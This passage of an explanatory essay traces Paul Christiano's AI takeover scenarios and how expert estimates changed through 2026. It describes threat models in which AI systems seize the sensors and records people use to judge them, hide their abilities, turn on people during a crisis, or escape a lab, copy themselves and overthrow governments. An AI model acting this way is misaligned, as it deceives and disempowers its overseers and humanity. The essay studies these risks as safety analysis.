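He then conceded that the essay had miscommunicated the end state. He said that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He also called Part I misleading, especially its last sentence, where people spread through the stars with their values as one weak force among many. He actually expected a robot takeover shortly after the events of Part I, "mostly because of the singularity", meaning runaway progress in AI, and guessed that the gap might be on the order of a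 year.

So Christiano did expect something like self-improvement, but he ended Part I before it arrived. He gave Shulman several reasons:

- By the time robot armies are killing everyone, it is far too late to do anything, so the story should focus on the moment when people lose control.
- Imagining killer robots makes people underestimate the alignment problem, because they think the hard part is giving an AI an objective that stops it from killing anyone.
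- He wanted to describe the part of the future that he could get roughly right whatever he believed about the singularity.

He also thought AI systems would have easier ways to succeed than winning a straightforward war against a united humanity. Emphasizing such a war could make human unity look like a solution when it would only buy time. Another commenter went further and imagined a takeover mostly by persuasion, with most of the fighting between humans.

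Shulman replied that people need to understand both how the world gets onto a bad path and where that path leads, and that Christiano's focus on how it gets there may have obscured the destination. The essay's reception supports Shulman. Clarke set out four possible degrees of severity for Part I because the text fits all of them. Nanotechnology also came up again when readers followed the story to its end. Donald Hobson, arguing in a comment on Clarke's post that Part I ends in extinction, imagined a law enforcement system using nanotechnology to rewire people's brains.

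### The exchange of 2022

Christiano discussed nanotechnology and self-improvement more directly in June 2022, after Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. In Yudkowsky's example of how a superintelligent system might win, it orders custom proteins online and uses them to build nanotechnology that kills everyone at the same moment. He argued that people have to align such a system on the first critical try, because nobody survives a failure. He also argued that practice on weaker systems may not help enough, since many of the worst problems don't appear until a system is dangerous.

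In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, published the same month, Christiano agreed with much of this. He thought AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity. He also thought AI would probably take years, and possibly only months, to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition.

Christiano thought it very unlikely that AI would use nanotechnology to overpower people. He argued that by the time AI systems could do so decisively, other AI systems would already have killed people in more boring ways or greatly advanced human research. A system could hide its abilities until it was ready, but developers keep training AI to do impressive things, which would select against systems that hold back. People should therefore see slightly less impressive feats before AI can build such nanotechnology.

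He disagreed about self-improvement for a similar reason. He expected it to look like AI systems doing research and development the way humans do, and gradually getting better at it. He thought there was no crucial threshold between systems that can improve themselves and those that can't. He also thought that by the time AI was improving itself very quickly, it would be making major contributions to other fields, including alignment.

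Christiano's argument gives good reason to expect warnings about AI's capabilities, but less reason to expect them about its goals. People would see from a series of increasingly impressive inventions that nanotechnology was getting closer, without learning whether the AI systems behind those inventions would use it against anyone.

### Seven ways to lose control

In 2021, Clarke and Samuel Martin compared seven prominent scenarios in which AI systems with undesirable goals end up making the most important decisions about the future. They sorted the scenarios by whether AI improves in a sudden jump, whether one system or many take over, and whether the misalignment is outer or inner.

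| Scenario | Speed | Systems in control | Misalignment | How people lose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Outer or inner | One system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's |
| Flash economy | Fast | Several | Outer | Systems take over whole industries within months and use up what people need to live |
| Part I | Slow | Many | Outer | Systems that pursue proxies gradually gain influence |
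| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Slow | Many | Outer | Systems seize the sensors and records that people use to judge them |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer | Systems maximise production until people can't survive |
| Part II | Slow | Many | Inner | Influence-seeking systems turn on people during a crisis |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | Slow | One | Outer or inner | One of many systems buys more hardware, improves itself and pulls ahead |

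Clarke and Martin thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky's "brain in a box" scenario becomes irreversible once the system has gone through an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement. In Part II, people lose control before any such explosion. If that is right, Christiano could leave out self-improvement without denying that it would come.

Clarke and Martin also expected the point of no return to come sooner in Part II than in Part I. The systems in Part I have to keep things looking good by standards that people set, which takes more skill than making sure people can't take back control. For the same reason, Clarke and Martin thought there was perhaps an even chance that the systems in Part I would leave some humans alone.

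The last row shows that a slow takeoff doesn't rule out a single winner. Suppose AI makes one company's research 100 times faster, but its discoveries still take as long to reach competitors as they do now. A one-year lead would give it as much advantage as a 100-year lead today. But if AI sped up everything equally, including the spread of ideas, a one-year lead would be as hard to get as a 100-year lead is now. Clarke and Martin expected something in between, with a faster takeoff making a single winner more likely.

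### What researchers thought in 2020

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers which scenarios they found most likely, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then divide 100% among the possible causes. On average they gave 16% to the superintelligence scenario, 18% to Part I and 16% to Part II. War and misuse together got about 26%, and "other scenarios" got 25%.

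These are shares of a risk, not the probabilities of each scenario. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the median respondent put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%. Multiplying that figure by Part I's average share would give Part I a probability of about 1.8%.

Respondents also disagreed a lot, despite the similar averages. Each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and nearly nine in ten respondents gave 10% or less to at least two of the options. Respondents also reported low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

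The survey covered people who already worked on these risks, and almost half of those invited didn't answer. Its organisers said they would do many things differently next time. They defined Part I to exclude any case where Part II or the superintelligence scenario also occurs. Christiano expected Part II to begin in a world that Part I had weakened, so the survey would count his version of events only as Part II.

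About 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. They may have done so because they thought something else was more likely to happen first, even if they had not come to doubt fast takeoff.

### Has takeoff been slow?

In February 2023 Christiano still expected AI to be very widely used before anything went badly wrong. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the most likely catastrophe happens in a world where AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code and would fight any war. He thought a single system might instead outmanoeuvre all of humanity, but considered this less likely.

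Since then, AI has improved quickly but without one enormous jump. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

The lack of a sudden jump supports Christiano's claim that slightly worse AI comes first. The economic half of his prediction has done less well. World output would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, and actual growth is far slower. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition, even if the technology had improved smoothly.

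There is also now direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

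The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other labs. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company had said it might "imminently" meet this threshold. Cotra thought it already had, and that a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration would put superintelligence within a year. In a separate review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the company's July models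 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Doubling the pace of research once doesn't cause an explosion, because the pace has to keep rising. In terms of Bostrom's ratio, it matters whether each improvement is harder to find than the last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This makes an explosion more plausible, but it doesn't show that no bottleneck will appear later.

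So far, self-improvement looks the way Christiano predicted in 2022, with AI systems helping people do ordinary research and gradually getting better at it. But it is happening before AI has transformed the wider economy, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

### Christiano's warning of November 2026

In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

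A week later, he told Dwarkesh Patel in a podcast interview that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year on the current trajectory (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

His estimates over the years answer different questions, so they can't show directly how much his view changed.

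| Date | What he estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | How much worse misalignment makes the future, in expectation | 10% |
| April 2023 | The probability that AI ever takes over | 22% |
| November 2026 | The probability of a takeover within a year | About 10% |
| November 2026 | The probability of a takeover within three years, if development continues as fast as possible | About 50% |

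The two figures from 2026 are compatible. A 50% risk over three years is about 21% a year if spread evenly, which is "significantly more" than 10%. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Christiano called his 10% "kind of a random number" and said it would be higher if AI came soon. He would therefore have predicted some of the increase, given how quickly AI has improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano's view also changed because AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

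Christiano now worries about self-improving AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his main concern for the very short term is the increasing automation of AI development. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario Christiano described, in which a swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that built it and copies itself to the outside world. Billions of superhuman copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government.

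This is close to the version that Christiano mentioned only in passing in 2019, where the same problems occur inside one lab. It relies on the lab having automated its own research, but doesn't need a society that has already automated its police and army.

Christiano kept other parts of the older story. In one of the Toronto lectures, he said that an AI system could recruit human allies, and that a person on the street might not know whether AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In the 2019 essay, he also expected the catastrophe to be hard to distinguish from an ordinary conflict, with many humans on the side of the AI systems.

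Not everyone expects events to move this fast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. If he is right, people may have more than a decade to deploy AI throughout society, enough time for both parts of the 2019 story, whereas Part I may hardly have time to begin if Kokotajlo is right.
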